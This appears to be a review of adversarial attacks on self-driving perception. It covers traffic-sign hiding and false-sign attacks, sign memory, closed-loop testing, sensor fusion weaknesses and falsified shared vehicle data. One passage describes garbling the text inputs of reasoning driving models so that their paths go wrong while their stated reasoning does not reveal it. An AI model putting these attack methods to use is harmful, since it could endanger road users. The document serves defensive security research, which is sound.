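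Uneven success along the approach widens the gap. Suppose an attack never works in the far half and always works in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it always fails to hide a sign, because the car has already stored the sign by the near half. The same attack always succeeds in creating a false sign. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so for a given average success rate, any unevenness makes hiding less likely and a false sign more likely than the table suggests.

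Measured rates fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues tested the hiding attack by Zhao and others on the model it was designed to attack, at six distance ranges.

| Distance to the sign | Frames in which the sign was hidden |
|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 84.6% |
| 5–10 m | 56.6% |
| 10–15 m | 82.0% |
| 15–20 m | 99.2% |
| 20–30 m (two bands) | 100% |

The six rates average 87.1%, but their product is 39%. The researchers' own figure, averaged over several speeds and storage times, is 45.1%. The success rates of the other two attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. Against models that the attacker had not seen, the three attacks averaged 39.1% per frame and 12.6% once memory was included. The second figure is closer to the 6.67% on real cars.

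The success rate per frame therefore overstates the effect of hiding attacks and understates that of appearing attacks, sometimes enough to reverse their ranking. Zhao and others designed a hiding attack and an appearing attack that used a false sign. Per frame, against the model they were built for, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the false sign. With memory included, the false sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On unfamiliar models, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%.

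The asymmetry is reversed for defenders, who need to restore only one correct detection during the approach to protect a real sign but have to block a false sign at every moment.

### When the label changes

Sign memory has a less obvious effect on a targeted attack, which replaces one label with another. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that the effect depends on whether a later reading overwrites an earlier one. The attack has to work while the sign is still far away if the car keeps the first reading, and close up if it keeps the latest. In the GhostStripe road tests, the chosen label appeared much more often close up than when the sign first came into view, so the same attack could be mediocre against a car that keeps the first reading and strong against one that keeps the latest.

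A car might also obey a stop sign after reading it correctly just once. An attacker who wants the car to read "speed limit" would then have to prevent every correct reading as the car approaches, so forcing that error would be at least as hard as hiding the sign. However, the same rule would make false stop signs more effective.

### From a false sign to a real stop

A car can display a false sign without changing how it drives. Two production cars displayed DiffSign's false signs in 97% of runs, but the researchers recorded what the display showed, not whether the cars slowed down. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested braking in a simulator. In ten runs from random starting positions, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster every time and never stopped for any of three earlier attacks.

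The researchers attribute this mainly to distance. Their detector recognised the poster from 30 metres but one of the earlier patterns only from about 15. At 50 km/h, a car braking at a moderate 4 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop, so detecting a false stop sign at 15 metres is too late for an ordinary stop, even if the car keeps the sign in memory. One detection may be enough to put a false sign on the display, but the detection must also happen early enough to stop the car.

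Errors in detecting objects can also have little or no effect on braking. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2023), Wang and others found that attacks could make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included.

Many tests of driving software replay a recorded drive, so they can't measure whether a wrong prediction changes what the vehicle does. The software proposes a path and the test scores it, but the recording continues unchanged. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the software's commands, so each decision changes what the cameras capture next. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that the two kinds of test can give conflicting results. It retrained two end-to-end driving networks, which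 go from sensor data to a planned path without separate modules, on scenes in which other vehicles behaved dangerously. One set of training scenes gave a network its lowest collision rate on a replayed test, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, compared with 37.5% before retraining.

Here too, success rates can greatly overstate an attack's effect on driving, even when that effect is serious. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test an adversarial patch on four end-to-end networks. On one drive, the patch had a 100% success rate against all four, while the collision rate of the two worst affected doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one network, without changing its collision rate. Over a wider set of drives, the patch increased the share of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one network.

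Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how sensor disturbances affect the driving of a full-size car. They applied 72 kinds of disturbance, including noise, blur, glare and missing lidar points, first to recorded data and then to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a 450-metre street. The camera system, which turned images directly into steering, could steer unstably and leave its lane under disturbances that had barely affected it on recorded data. The disturbances consistently worsened the lidar system's detection, but the size of that loss was a poor predictor of how the car would drive.

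These were simulated faults, not attacks designed to succeed, and the steering network was small and based on an old design. Still, a defender can't safely ignore an error that looks mild in the laboratory, because small steering errors can add up as the car drifts into positions that the network's training data rarely covered.

Newer driving models also state their reasoning in words, which could warn of a bad decision. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the text instructions given to two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models without changing the camera images. In closed-loop simulation, this pushed the car's path off course in up to 72% of cases. The stated reasoning and the path often did not change together, so software that checked only the reasoning would miss some dangerous paths. The attack requires access to the text input, which a person at the roadside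 would not normally have.

An attacker can sometimes choose where the car ends up. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker's car drives in front of the victim and displays a series of patches, each selected to make the victim's end-to-end driving system follow the attacker's route. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination in 34 of 39 trials. The attacker's car drove so that both vehicles obeyed traffic lights and stop signs, so a passenger might notice only that the car had taken a wrong turning. The attack also worked on a physical test platform.

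None of these 2026 studies tested a production car.

### What a second sensor adds

Sensor fusion lets a car check one sensor against another, but its value depends on how the car resolves disagreements, for example when an attacker controls the camera's output but cannot affect the lidar.

- If the car reacts to any object that either sensor detects, the attacker cannot hide a real object but can create a false one.
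- If the car reacts only to objects that both sensors detect, the attacker cannot create a false object but can hide a real one.

Adding radar and following the majority would block both if all three sensors can detect the object. Only the camera can read signs and traffic lights, so none of these rules helps much with them.

Many systems don't follow such a rule. They merge the sensors' data inside a neural network before detecting any objects, and training determines how much weight the network gives a corrupted camera. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop simulation, attacking only the cameras. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves it.

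| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Faint ghost objects, every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Strong coloured stripes, every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Strong coloured stripes, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Continuous blur, the attack closest to blocking the view, made both systems leave their lane and get stuck, although their other sensors were working, because the fusion had not learned to work without the camera. Interfuser generally did better, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that limits its commands. This caution also made Interfuser drive so slowly that it ran out of time even without an attack.

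The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because the researchers used only one 1,130-metre route. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the milder attacks, higher than with no attack. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss for this reason. In the small-robot experiment, by contrast, dropped frames barely affected the slow vehicle's steering.

Despite such results, researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would withstand the attack they have just demonstrated. Khan and colleagues found that only 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed offered defences designed for threats to several sensors or to fusion itself. Only seven of the 48 attacked systems that use fusion, and Khan and colleagues name just four that interfered with several sensors together. They blame a "false assumption" that redundancy makes fusion secure.

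To show the danger, the reviewers simulated sensor data in which a picture of a pedestrian was added to the camera images and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, so that both sensors appeared to detect a person in the same place. A system that looks for agreement would be more confident in this false pedestrian than in one detected by only one sensor. The reviewers did not build the attack, however. Even when fusion doesn't make an attack impossible, it makes it harder, because an attacker on a real road would have to align the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, get infrared light past the camera's filter, and time the lidar pulses precisely.

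Some designs let vehicles share what their sensors detect, so that one car can see round a corner through another's lidar. An attacker who joins the exchange can falsify it. In closed-loop simulations by *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a false obstacle made a car brake unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads, slowing it by about half within a second. False data that shifted a stopped vehicle out of the car's lane delayed its braking in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst case the car was still doing 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The false obstacle worked more often, but with so few trials the difference could be chance. The study's own defence, which checks the shared data, flagged all 22 attacks.

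A second source must also trigger a response in time. In Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control simulation, emergency braking with its own camera prevented only about half the crashes because it started too late.

Maps are the main check on sign recognition, but it is unclear how many cars use them this way. For 12 of 13 major brands with sign recognition, including all the brands they tested, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in websites or manuals that the cars combined the camera with a map. They tested with temporary signs on a car park roof, which would not have been on any map, so the tests don't show what a map would have changed. A car that stops wherever its map shows a stop sign could defeat an attack that hides the sign. But a map offers little protection against a false stop sign, because the car must still obey signs missing from the map, such as temporary ones put up by road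 crews.
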